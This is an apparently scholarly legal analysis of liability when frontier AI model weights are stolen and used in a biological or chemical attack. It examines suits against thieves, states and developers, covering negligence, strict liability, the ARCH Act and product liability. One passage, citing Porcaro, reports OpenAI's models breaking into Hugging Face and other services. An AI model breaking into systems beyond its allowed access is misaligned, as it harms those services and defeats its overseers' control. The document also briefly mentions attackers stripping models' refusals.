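The US government has begun to use sanctions against targets its courts can't reach. In February 2026, on the day Williams was sentenced, it imposed its first sanctions under a 2022 law on stolen trade secrets. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions can block a target's assets and make it harder for the target to do business, but they don't normally transfer those assets to victims.

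Victims can also sue people who help terrorists, and some of those helpers may be able to pay damages. Federal law allows claims against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism by a designated organisation. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a claim over an Islamic State attack in Istanbul. It held that failing to remove the group's supporters from a social network was not knowingly helping with that attack. A developer whose weights were stolen would have an even stronger defence, because it never chose to serve the group.

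### Suing a foreign state

Suppose instead that a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights and the group later obtained them. The state could afford at least the smaller loss, but the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign states from lawsuits in American courts unless an exception applies. One exception covers deaths and injuries in the United States caused by a state's wrongful act, but courts generally require the whole wrong to have happened there. This is a serious problem for victims of hacking. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad.

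The exceptions for terrorism go further. The older one applies only to states on the US government's list of sponsors of terrorism, which has long included Iran but not China or Russia. It covers killings by those states and material support for such killings, and is largely limited to American victims.

The Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (2016) allows claims against any foreign state over an act of international terrorism in the United States, even if the state's own wrongful act took place abroad. Negligence by the state is not enough. The victims would have a plausible claim if the agency gave the model to the group knowing what the group planned, but the claim would probably fail if the agency merely failed to guard its stolen copy. Victims could reply that the original theft was deliberate, but they would then have to persuade a court that the theft was closely enough connected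 to the deaths.

Such cases are also slow. Families of people killed on 11 September 2001 have been suing Saudi Arabia, which denies involvement, since the early 2000s. A judge did not rule until August 2025 that the main claims could proceed under the 2016 Act. Winning would not guarantee payment, because a separate immunity protects a state's property. American courts have awarded victims of terrorism many billions of dollars against Iran, and most of that money remains unpaid.

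### When a state is responsible under international law

One government could also bring a claim against another. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published the most widely used rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under these rules, a state is responsible for what its own agencies do, even if they exceed their orders, and for what a private group does on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

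That second test is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The court held the United States responsible for that support but not for the rebels' abuses, because it did not find that the United States had enough control over the operations in which they took place. In the hypothetical, an intelligence agency's theft of the model would be the state's own act, but an attack by a group that later bought the model usually would not be.

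The theft may not breach international law, which has no general ban on spying. The court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. Any compensation would go to the victims' government, which would decide how to share it out.

### Whether the weapons treaties reach model weights

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban the development, production and possession of these weapons, but neither mentions AI. A state would violate the first convention by using a stolen model to develop a biological weapon, but not by merely possessing the model.

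The chemical weapons treaty covers help for private groups more clearly than the biological one. It forbids states to assist "anyone", in any way, with a banned activity, which could cover handing a model to terrorists for that purpose. The biological treaty forbids transferring agents and weapons to any recipient, but its ban on assistance refers only to states, groups of states and international organisations. It therefore covers supplying a model to a terrorist cell less clearly, even though biology is where a model could probably help most. The biological treaty also has no inspectors, and those under the chemical treaty inspect chemical facilities, not data centres.

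UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, partly fills this gap. It forbids every state to give "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. (It doesn't mention radiological weapons.) That wording is broad enough to cover giving a group an AI model to use in an attack. States must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts, as the United States has done.

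The resolution also requires states to secure and control "related materials". These include technology that could be used to design or make such weapons, but only if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers it or a state has put it on a national control list. No treaty appears to cover the weights of general-purpose models. The abandoned American export rule of January 2025 would have put the most advanced closed weights on a control list, and the United States could then have argued that the duty applied to those weights.

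Resolution 1540 probably doesn't require any government to make developers secure their model weights. Even if it did, the duty would fall on the government, and victims could not use it to sue a company for damages.

### Why victims would turn to the developer

The developer has a known address, assets that a court can reach, and probably some insurance. If a court ordered it to pay damages, it could try to recover the money from the thieves, but it would face the same difficulties as the victims and would probably bear most of the damages itself. It would therefore have a strong reason to argue that it owed strangers no duty to protect them from criminals.

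## Suing the developer for negligence

To win a negligence claim against the developer in the hypothetical, the victims must prove duty, breach, causation and losses that courts compensate. No American court appears to have decided such a claim over a stolen AI model, so both sides would have to argue from older cases about bombs, hijackings and stolen chemicals.

### When a defendant must guard against criminals

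American courts generally start from the rule that nobody has to prevent a stranger's crime. Judges worry that liability would otherwise have no limit, and they think it unfair to make one person pay for what another chose to do.

The exceptions differ from state to state. Oklahoma recognises one where the defendant has a special responsibility towards the victim, as a landlord has towards a tenant, and another where the defendant's own actions exposed the victim to a high and recognisable risk of crime. New York judges consider whether the defendant's relationship with the criminal or the victim put it in the best position to prevent the harm. They also weigh policy questions, such as what society expects and how many people could sue.

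The developer has no relationship with people who happen to catch a disease, so their claim would have to rest on the developer's own conduct. They would argue that it built something dangerous and kept it where thieves could reach it. The developer would reply that the danger came from the thieves.

An unforeseeable crime can also defeat causation by breaking the legal link between the developer's carelessness and the deaths. A jury usually decides whether it did, but a judge decides whether the developer had a duty and can do so at the start of the case. If the judge finds no duty then, the case ends before the victims see any of the developer's records.

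### Bombs, hijackings and stolen chemicals

Courts have ruled both ways on defendants who failed to stop a crime.

| Defendant | Crime | Ruling | How the claim ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICI, a fertiliser maker | Bombing in Oklahoma City in 1995, which killed 168 people | No duty; on appeal, the bombing broke the causal link | Dismissed |
| Arcadian and other fertiliser makers | Bombing of the World Trade Center in 1993, which killed six | No duty | Dismissed |
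| Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the Center | The same bombing | Negligent, according to a jury, but immune as a public body | Victims lost on appeal |
| Airlines and their security firms | Hijackings of 11 September 2001 | Duty to people on the ground | Settled without a trial on liability |
| Kelco, a chemical manufacturer | Employee's theft of acid, which she threw at a relative | No duty, and the theft broke the causal link | Jury's award of $485,000 overturned |
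| Buffalo's school board | Teenagers' theft of chemicals, which later burned a child | Duty, and the theft did not break the causal link | Victim won |

In *Gaines-Tabb v. Ici Explosives USA, Inc* (1996), a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed the case, holding that selling fertiliser had not exposed the public to a high and recognisable risk of crime. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1998 on a different ground, which was that the Oklahoma City bombing was an unforeseeable and independent crime, according to LexPlug's summary, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*.

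In *Port Auths. of NY and NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999), the Port Authority sued fertiliser makers, arguing that they should have made fertiliser that could not explode. It pointed to a disaster in Texas City half a century earlier that had killed 468 people. The Port Authority lost because the product became dangerous only after terrorists had altered it, when the makers no longer controlled it.

Victims of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing also sued the Port Authority over security at the Center. In 1985 its own staff had warned that somebody could leave a car bomb in the public garage under the towers and had recommended closing the garage to the public, but the Port Authority kept it open. In 2005 a jury put 68% of the blame on the Port Authority and 32% on the terrorists. New York's highest court threw out the verdict in 2011 because it considered the security decisions a government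 function for which the agency was immune. A private developer could not claim that immunity. The case shows how harshly a jury may judge a defendant that ignored its own staff's warnings, but it isn't a precedent for holding such a defendant liable.

The airlines sued over the September 11 attacks accepted that they owed a duty to their passengers, and that they would owe one to people on the ground if a badly maintained aircraft fell on a house. They argued that a deliberate attack was different. Judge Alvin Hellerstein, of the federal district court in Manhattan, disagreed in *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003). He reasoned that the airlines controlled who boarded, that they screened passengers because of the danger of hijacking, and that nobody was better placed to prevent a hijacking. No hijacker had flown an airliner into a building before, but he considered a crash that kills people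 on the ground a foreseeable result of losing control of the cockpit. Hellerstein also let claims proceed against Boeing over cockpit doors that hijackers could force.

Judge Hellerstein did limit the airlines' duty of care. In *In re September 11 Litigation* (2009), he held that American Airlines owed no duty to the victims of United's flight, because it had neither screened nor carried those passengers. In 2012 he rejected a claim against United over Tower 7, which collapsed after an American Airlines aircraft brought down the tower next to it. United's only connection was a shared checkpoint in Portland, Maine, where two of the hijackers had begun their trip. Claims Journal (2012) quotes his conclusion that these events were not within United's "range of apprehension".

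The Kelco case is the closest to an insider's theft of model weights. Valerie Jones, a laboratory technician with a good record, took a cupful of acid from an unlocked cabinet and threw it in her sister-in-law's face. In *Henry v. Merck and Company, Inc* (1989), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that even careless storage would not make the company liable. It adopted the reasoning of a Nebraska court in a case about poison stolen from a university laboratory. That court said that if employers were liable for such crimes, a grocer would be liable whenever a worker stole rat poison and used it on someone.

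New York's highest court reached the opposite result in *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983). Two teenagers with summer jobs at a school took chemicals from a poorly secured storeroom and left them outside, where an eight-year-old found them and was burned. The court held that the school should have guarded against this kind of theft. Hellerstein relied on the case for the rule that a foreseeable crime does not break the causal link.

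### Which cases a stolen model resembles

The developer would rely on *Henry*, but its reasoning applies poorly to model weights. The Tenth Circuit stressed that the acid was a common product, found in every car battery, and that nobody had shown it to be a usual target for thieves or a usual weapon. Frontier weights are hard to get and an obvious target for thieves, and developers themselves publish reports on how their models could help someone make a weapon. Even if the bribed engineer had a spotless record, a developer that knows insiders sometimes take bribes can guard against bribery without suspecting any particular employee.

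Like fertiliser, a model is useful to many people and harmless without other materials and a lot of work. The group also altered the model by removing its refusals. But the fertiliser makers sold their product on the open market and had no control over who bought it. Hellerstein used that difference to distinguish them from the airlines, which did control access. The developer is much more like an airline in this respect, because it was trying to keep the weights away from everyone outside the company, and the victims' complaint is that it did so badly.

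The comparison depends on how the user gets access to the model. A developer that provides access through an account can monitor the customer and cut him off, so it resembles the airlines at least as much as the fertiliser maker. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it gives up that control, as a fertiliser maker does when it sells a bag. It would still have to explain why it did so when it knew the model might help someone make a weapon.

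The developer's best argument is probably that too much happened between the theft and the attack. The weights passed from the engineer to the gang, then to the broker and then to the group, which worked for months before the attack. In 2001, New York's highest court refused to impose a general duty on gun makers towards victims of shootings, partly because guns passed through so many people between the maker and the shooter. The ruling on Tower 7 also supports the developer's argument.

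The number of possible victims would also count against a duty. Hellerstein accepted that the September 11 victims on the ground might be numerous, but did not see that as a problem because they were a limited group. He also noted that Congress had capped the defendants' liability at the limits of their insurance. The developer has no such cap, and in a pandemic the claimants could include anyone who caught the disease.

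A judge could reasonably decide either way. The airline cases seem the better guide to the theft, while the gun and Tower 7 rulings are more relevant to what happened afterwards. The victims would have the strongest case if the thief sold directly to the attackers and the developer had warned of such a sale in its own documents.

### What counts as reasonable care

If the judge finds that the developer owed the victims a duty of care, the victims must show what the developer should have done differently. In the hypothetical, the developer had reached only SL2, which leaves out many protections against insiders, so one engineer could copy the weights without help.

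Under the T.J. Hooper case, a developer does not have a complete defence just because its competitors were no better protected. In 1928 the tug T.J. Hooper, which had no working radio, and another tug lost their coal barges in a gale off the American coast, while other tugs that had heard the forecast took shelter. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. This reasoning applies to inexpensive, proven measures such as requiring a second person to approve access to weights. It applies much less well to the sealed networks of SL5, which nobody had shown to be workable at a frontier developer.

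Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that many developers may already be breaching their duty of care. NIST's guidance on generative AI suggests that a company should have a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues say that many frontier laboratories appear to have no such plan, and that a laboratory would be liable for any damage caused by its lack of one. They also expect courts to consider the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023.

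Even if a court accepted such documents as evidence, failing to follow one of NIST's suggestions would hardly be a breach by itself, since NIST tells companies to apply the framework according to their needs and resources. The omission must also have caused the harm. A plan to halt a dangerous model would not have stopped an engineer from copying it, so the victims would do better to cite RAND's measures against insiders, or a promise that the developer made in its own framework and failed to keep.

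Binding federal standards could make it harder for victims to prove negligence. In 2011 Hellerstein ruled that federal aviation rules, not state standards of reasonableness, set the standard of care for airport security. The last family still suing over a death settled 12 days later. *The September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attack and Litigation Aftermath* (Barry and Kwarta, 2019) attributes the settlement to the ruling; Barry was American Airlines' lawyer in the litigation. No comparable federal standard exists for securing model weights, so a developer can't yet argue that federal rules displace state standards of care.

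Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, expects courts to define reasonable care narrowly. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he should have bought a lighter car. Weil thinks courts will similarly ask whether a developer used well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built the model at all. He is a law professor who favours strict liability and uses this to argue for it, but his description of how courts behave is convincing.

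If the model was stolen, this narrow approach may not weaken the victims' case much, because they can point to a particular missing control. It is a bigger obstacle if the developer took every standard precaution and the model was too dangerous for any company to guard. It could also defeat a claim over published weights, unless the court treats the decision to publish as a separate act that could itself be negligent.

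### Weighing the cost of security against the risk

In 1947 Learned Hand offered a formula for reasonable care in another barge case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Under it, a defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. That loss is the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

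Suppose, for illustration, that better security costs the developer $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%. With the same invented probabilities as in the earlier worked example, the added risk of an attack falls from 0.05% a year to 0.01%, a reduction of 0.04 percentage points. The expected loss prevented is:

0.0004 × $30 billion = $12 million a year, if doctors contain the outbreak

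0.0004 × $10 trillion = $4 billion a year, if the disease spreads around the world

If we assume the smaller loss, the security costs almost 17 times what it saves, so the developer was not negligent in going without it. The security saves 20 times what it costs if we assume the larger loss. The cost equals the savings at a loss of $500 billion.

The calculation should include both figures, each weighted by its probability, because nobody knew beforehand how an attack would turn out. If a successful attack has a 5% chance of causing the $10 trillion pandemic and a 95% chance of causing the $30 billion outbreak, the average loss is about $529 billion and the security is just worth buying, but at a 4% chance of a pandemic it isn't. A jury would therefore have to decide whether that chance was 5% or 4%, on evidence that could hardly settle the question.

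The other inputs are just as uncertain. In the earlier example, the chance that a stolen copy reaches an attacker ranged from 1% to 30%, and the amount the model added to the attacker's chance of success ranged from 1 to 20 percentage points. The security costs more than the losses it prevents if the loss is the smaller one, even with both inputs at the top of their ranges ($144 million prevented a year), or if both are at the bottom, even with the larger loss ($80 million a year).

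The victims can also improve their case by challenging the omission of one inexpensive control instead of the whole security budget. Suppose that a second approval for copying weights costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 8%. Even if the loss from misuse is only $30 billion, the control prevents $3 million a year in expected losses, which is more than it costs.

Security also saves the developer money. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion in lost business, cutting the chance by eight percentage points saves an expected $80 million a year and reduces the net cost of the full programme to $120 million. Few juries make such calculations. Judges normally tell them to consider what a reasonable company would have done, and jurors who have just heard about thousands of deaths may give little weight to a probability of 0.05%.

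### Whether the theft and the model made the difference

To prove causation, the victims must show that reasonable security would more likely than not have stopped the theft, and that the attack would more likely than not have failed without the model.

The first part is fairly easy to show for the full $200 million programme, which would have cut the chance of theft from 10% to 2% and so prevented about 80% of the thefts that happen without it. The cheap control would have prevented only 20% of them, so victims who rely on it need facts about this particular theft. If the engineer was working alone when he copied the weights, a rule requiring a second person's approval would probably have stopped him, even if it would not stop most thefts.

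For the model's role, lawyers could borrow a test from cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, where nobody can tell which patients would have fallen ill anyway. In 1995 a federal appeals court required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The same reasoning works for attacks. Suppose that 1,000 similar groups each attempt one, and that 50 would succeed without the model and 100 with it. Of the 100 successes, 50 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference in any one of them is 50%. If the model multiplies the chance of success by U, the general formula is:

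Chance that the model made the difference = 1 − 1/U

The result exceeds one half only when U is greater than 2. In the earlier example, the model doubled the chance of success from 5% to 10%, so U was exactly 2 and the victims would narrowly lose.

The formula assumes that the model never ruined an attempt that would have succeeded without it. If the model's bad advice did ruin some of those attempts, more than half of the successes in the example must have depended on the model, so 1 − 1/U is a minimum. Like the earlier worked example, the formula also assumes that the group would have tried without the model. If the group tried only because it had the model, its success depended on the model whatever the value of U.

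Each part of the causation argument can also be more likely than not while the two together are not. If U is 2.5, the chance that the model made the difference is 60%. Multiplying this by the 80% chance that better security would have stopped the theft gives 48%. U would have to be above about 2.7 for the combined chance to exceed one half. Courts usually let a jury consider each disputed fact separately, so the victims might win anyway, but the developer's lawyers would certainly point out that the combined chance is below one half.

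### Why trial results are a poor substitute for U

No published trial measures U, because the trials compare scores on questions, plans or laboratory tasks, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a higher chance of killing people. If lawyers put the published figures into the formula, the 4.16-fold gain on written questions gives 76% and the pooled laboratory estimate of 1.42 gives 30%, and each side could find an expert to defend the figure it preferred.

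Gains on single tasks can understate a model's effect on the whole effort. If a model raises the chance of success by a factor of 1.2 at each of four stages, it raises the overall chance by a factor of 2.07, just enough to pass the test. Gains on single tasks can also overstate the effect, because the model might help a great deal with planning but not at all with the stage where most groups fail.

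The trials also recruit students and other volunteers, who are poor stand-ins for a group that succeeded with help from the defendant's model. Such a group was probably more skilled than average, so it may have needed the model less or been able to use it better.

The comparison with an internet search is the victims' biggest problem, because without the stolen model the group could have downloaded a free one. If the stolen model multiplies the chance of success by four and the best free model multiplies it by three, then U is 4 divided by 3, and the chance that a successful attack depended on the stolen model is only 25%. As open-weight models improve, developers of closed models will find this defence easier to use.

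Evidence about what happened in a particular case is worth more than an average, and not all courts treat the doubling test as a fixed rule. In 1992, for example, New Jersey's highest court held that a worker's family could rely on studies showing less than a doubling of cancer risk if other evidence supported their case.

### How lost evidence could decide the case

The group's own conversations with the model might settle the question. If they showed that the group had been stuck for two months until the model found the mistake, a jury could decide without hearing any statistics that the model made the difference. If they showed mostly wrong answers, the claim would probably fail. But the group may have destroyed these records. The victims have the burden of proof, so missing records normally help the developer.

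Captured attackers might describe how they used the model, but a jury might never hear their accounts. Before the planned September 11 trial, Judge Hellerstein excluded a summary of what Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, had told his interrogators, because he might have said it under torture. The judge also refused to let the airlines question FBI agents, partly on grounds of national security. The airlines wanted to use that testimony to help show that the hijackers would have succeeded whatever security did. According to Barry and Kwarta, the judge would still have let them argue the point at trial. A court hearing a case about a biological weapon would probably face even more secrecy, because the most important evidence could also teach somebody how to make one.

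Victims may be able to get round the problem if the developer deliberately deleted records, such as logs of who had access to the weights, once it expected a lawsuit. A federal judge can then tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the developer. This wouldn't apply to the group's own records.

A California case from 1970, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, may be more useful. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and nobody saw how it happened. The state's highest court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer. Victims of an attack that used a stolen model could similarly argue that the developer's monitoring would have recorded the attackers' requests if the weights had never left its servers. This would extend *Haft* well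 beyond its facts, but if a court accepted the argument, the developer would have to prove that the attack would have succeeded without its model.

### Which losses the victims could claim

A developer found negligent would owe only part of the cost of the attack. In New York, people can sue for death, injury and property damage, but not for purely financial losses. The state's highest court set that limit after two construction collapses closed busy parts of Manhattan and businesses sued for lost trade. A restaurant that closed during the outbreak would therefore get nothing, and much of the $10 trillion in the pandemic case could not be recovered in court.

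If a court left the same losses out of the Hand formula, the case for better security would be weaker but might still hold. Even if only a tenth of the $10 trillion counted, the loss would be $1 trillion, twice the $500 billion at which the $200 million programme pays for itself.

Businesses also can't claim for the loss of their staff. The bond dealer Cantor Fitzgerald lost 658 employees on September 11 and sought nearly $1 billion from American Airlines, but Hellerstein rejected the part of the claim based on their deaths. The company leasing the World Trade Center claimed $13.7 billion in uninsured losses, but he limited its recovery to the $2.8 billion it had recently agreed to pay for the leases.

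Most of these claims were settled. In 2010 Hellerstein approved a settlement in which insurers paid $1.2 billion for property claims of $4.4 billion. Barry and Kwarta attribute this discount of about 72% to the difficulty of proving liability and damages. If victims of a $30 billion attack accepted the same discount, the developer would still have to pay $8.4 billion.

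## Liability without proof of negligence, and proposals to limit liability

In a negligence case, the victims must show what the developer should have done differently, and most of the evidence is in the developer's own files. American law on abnormally dangerous activities and on defective products can relieve injured people of much of that burden. Campaigners want legislatures to extend both bodies of law to frontier models, while OpenAI has backed a bill that would protect developers from most lawsuits over the worst disasters. Even under strict liability, the victims would have to show that the model made a difference to the attack.

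### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts apply strict liability to blasting because care can't make it entirely safe, and the blasting company chooses to put its neighbours at risk for its own profit. Courts have also applied it to some crop dusting and hazardous waste disposal.

Judges, not juries, decide which activities carry liability without proof of negligence. They often follow one of two Restatements, which are summaries of American law by a body of judges, professors and lawyers. The older one, from 1977, lists six factors: the likelihood of harm, its seriousness, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its surroundings, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) quotes the newer one, which has only two requirements. The activity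 must pose a foreseeable, major risk of physical harm that remains "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors", and it must not be in common usage.

The older Restatement says little about harm resulting from a crime. It keeps the defendant liable if a stranger's unexpected carelessness or recklessness sets off the danger, but doesn't mention deliberate acts. Two cases about stolen explosives show that liability can depend heavily on where the harm happens.

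In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings up to two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's highest court ruled that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable, because an explosion at the site was the danger that storing explosives created. Indiana's highest court reached the opposite result in *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone* (1981), where a man had stolen a company's dynamite and used it weeks later to bomb a house more than 100 miles away. The court held that his crime, not the company's storage, was the legal cause of the harm.

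Stolen weights resemble the Indiana dynamite more closely, because they do no harm on the server and become dangerous only when someone uses them elsewhere. Victims could reasonably reply that theft is the main danger of storing weights, so a judge who found storage abnormally dangerous for that reason would have little reason to excuse the developer when a theft led to an attack. Their hardest task would be persuading the judge that storage is abnormally dangerous in the first place.

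### Whether the doctrine fits a frontier model

Weil argues that nobody knows how to build a reliably safe frontier model, and that training with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations is plainly not in common usage. He also thinks fixed safety rules encourage developers to do only what the rules require. A developer that had to pay for any harm would have a reason to look for precautions that no court or legislature had thought of.

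Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, makes a similar case in response to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face and other services. He points out that under strict liability, juries would not have to decide what cutting-edge research implies about reasonable care. He accepts that the doctrine traditionally covers injuries and property damage rather than stolen data, but this limit would not be a problem for the victims of a weapon.

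A bigger problem is that the danger from a stolen model comes from misuse. Under the newer Restatement, the question is whether a serious risk remains when "all actors" take reasonable care. The thief and the attacker are also actors, and there would be no attack if they took such care. In 1985 a federal appeals court reasoned similarly when it refused to treat handgun sales as abnormally dangerous, because the harm came from what criminals did with the guns. Weil's argument therefore fits a model that escapes human control better than one that a criminal steals.

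The common-usage requirement is also less clear than Weil suggests. Few companies train frontier models, but many people use them. Power lines are also run by only a few companies, but courts have generally not treated them as abnormally dangerous, partly because nearly everyone depends on them.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence because it accounts better for benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model would earn its developer $2 billion in profit, give other people $10 billion in benefits and cause $3 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $9 billion from its release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and would not release it. If the benefits to others were only $500 million, society would lose $500 million, but under a negligence rule a careful developer would still release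 the model and keep its profit.

Weil replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for harm they cause, and that a model whose benefits to society exceed its harms should still be profitable. That holds only if the developer can charge for enough of the benefit. A company that publishes its model's weights can charge for very little of the benefit, so strict liability would discourage open release most. Weil accepts some loss to open-source development in exchange for safety. Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, suggested softening the effect by limiting strict liability to the largest developers or letting companies apply for protection from it.

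The social-value argument is much weaker as a defence of poor security, which benefits hardly anyone except the company that saves the money. But negligence already covers poor security. Strict liability would mainly add liability for thefts that reasonable care could not have prevented, such as a top-priority operation by a leading state. For those thefts, it would in effect charge the company for having trained the model.

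Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. This is a fair criticism of liability in general, but it may apply more to negligence than to strict liability. In a negligence case, a written warning from a developer's staff can prove that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't need that proof, though they could still use the developer's tests to show what the model could do.

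No American court appears to have applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to training or storing a model. Weil concedes that judges may hesitate to call any kind of software development abnormally dangerous. Victims would probably need a legislature to extend strict liability to these activities.

### What the ARCH Act would do

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for states to adopt. It has no legal force until a state passes it. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives the institute's reasons. It compares frontier AI to storing explosives and says that victims "can't prove what they can't see".

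The Act applies if a model causes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Casualties are totaled over 12 months, so five chemical attacks that each killed 20 people within that period would qualify. If an attack killed 99 people and met none of the other tests, their families would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

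*Which developers count.* The Act covers only developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. It puts the figure in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. The Act defines a frontier model by what it can do, not by the computing power used to train it. A company that has passed the threshold once could therefore be liable for a smaller model that is dangerous enough, but the Act would not cover a company that has never passed it, however dangerous its model.

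All the frontier developers that contributed to a model are jointly and severally liable, meaning victims can collect the full amount from any one of them. That company can then ask the others for their share. If one of two developers was 30% responsible for a $30 billion loss and the other was bankrupt, the first could owe the whole $30 billion instead of $9 billion.

Under this rule, an American company could be liable for an attack that used an unauthorised distilled copy of its model. The Act covers the developer of any model from which another was distilled, and doesn't say that the developer must have agreed to the distillation. If the copier had never passed the computing threshold, it would owe nothing under the Act, and the American company might have to pay everything. The company's best defence would be a clause that excludes contributions too remote to be a legal cause of the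 harm.

The Act does not make hosting companies, cloud providers, universities or ordinary users liable unless they are part of a frontier developer's group, though they remain liable under other laws. If a cloud company carelessly let a thief copy a developer's weights, the developer could be strictly liable, while the cloud company would face only an ordinary negligence claim.

Victims can sue, individually or as a group, within six years of when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. A developer can't use its terms of service to force victims into private arbitration, or make a smaller business cover its liability. The state attorney general can also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if infrastructure is disrupted.

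### Stolen weights under the ARCH Act

The Act's general rule makes a frontier developer strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model" and does not require that the developer released the model. The Act never mentions theft, but on a plain reading this rule covers harm caused by a stolen model. The institute's example of helping to develop a bioweapon suggests that it meant the Act to cover deliberate misuse.

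The developer would have two main answers. First, the Act labels "development, training, and release" as abnormally dangerous, but not storage. Second, it rules out the defence that the model acted on its own, but does not address a defence based on someone else's crime, so a judge could decide that the thief or the attacker, rather than the developer, legally caused the deaths. The victims seem to have the better argument, since the Act's stated purpose is to give them a remedy without proof of negligence, but they could not count on winning.

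Under a separate clause, developers that publish their weights are strictly liable for harm from any use of the model or its descendants. The harm must have been reasonably foreseeable and must have happened within five years of release, neither of which the general rule requires.

Suppose one developer's model weights are stolen in January 2028, and another developer publishes similar weights that month. In February 2033, attackers use each model to kill 200 people. The publisher owes nothing under the open-release clause because more than five years have passed. The developer whose weights were stolen could still owe full compensation. Lawyers might argue that the general rule also applies to the publisher, but that would make the five-year limit pointless, and courts usually avoid such readings.

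As written, the Act is therefore harsher on a developer that tried to protect its weights than on one that published them. In practice, the publisher might face more claims in the first five years, because far more people would have its model, and the Act leaves less doubt that the publisher must pay. Few companies would publish a valuable model just to benefit from the time limit.

Arnold warned in 2023 of a similar problem. If the law penalised theft but not publication, he argued, developers might publish to avoid liability, because "what has been published openly can’t be stolen". A state that adopted the ARCH Act could reduce the imbalance by mentioning theft explicitly and giving stolen weights the same time limit. It could also lower the liability of a developer that had met a stated security level, which would give companies a stronger reason to reach it.

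### Whether a model is a product

Product liability makes a commercial seller pay for injuries from foreseeable uses of a defective product, as LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, its design, or the information given to users. In design cases, many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which involves much of the same weighing of costs and benefits as negligence.

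Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have not settled whether they cover AI models. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product claim proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, but only for flaws in the app's design, not for the ideas it expressed. A developer would compare a model's weapons advice to the contents of the mushroom encyclopedia. The victims would reply that they were suing over weak filters, which are part of the design.

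The case against the developer depends heavily on how the attacker got access to the model. If the attacker used an ordinary account, the victims could argue that safer filters were available. If the developer published the weights, they could argue that it should have left dangerous material out of the training data, since that protection lasts longer than refusals. The developer would reply that the attacker had altered the model. The makers of the fertiliser used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing won with a similar argument, but they had less warning than a developer whose staff know how easily users can remove refusals.

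A product claim over stolen weights is even weaker, because the developer never sold the thief a copy. Ramakrishnan lists weight storage, open release and internal use among the situations that product liability covers poorly.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, the companion to the ARCH Act, is meant to remove these doubts. It would make every frontier model a product, even if customers reach it only over the internet, and treat its developer as the manufacturer. It sets no minimum number of deaths for liability. It also covers any company that controls a frontier model, even one that hasn't passed the computing threshold, so it could apply to a firm that had distilled someone else's model.

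Under the companion bill, a court deciding whether a model was defective would have to consider whether the developer had taken enough care to prevent theft of the weights. This is an odd way to define a defect, because a stolen model works the same however well the developer guarded it. It also brings back much of the argument about reasonable care. But it would give victims a clearer claim over a theft than the ARCH Act does.

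Under the bill, the developer of a published model could blame someone else's changes only if it proved that those changes were unforeseeable and caused the harm. It could not blame changes that it should have known the release would make possible. The court would also consider whether the model's safeguards could withstand further training. Such training can usually remove current models' refusals, so publishing a model with dangerous abilities would carry a high risk of liability.

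The bill would also require developers to keep their test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years, and a judge could hold missing records against them. These records would help victims show how a developer had guarded its weights, but they wouldn't include the attackers' own conversations with a stolen model.

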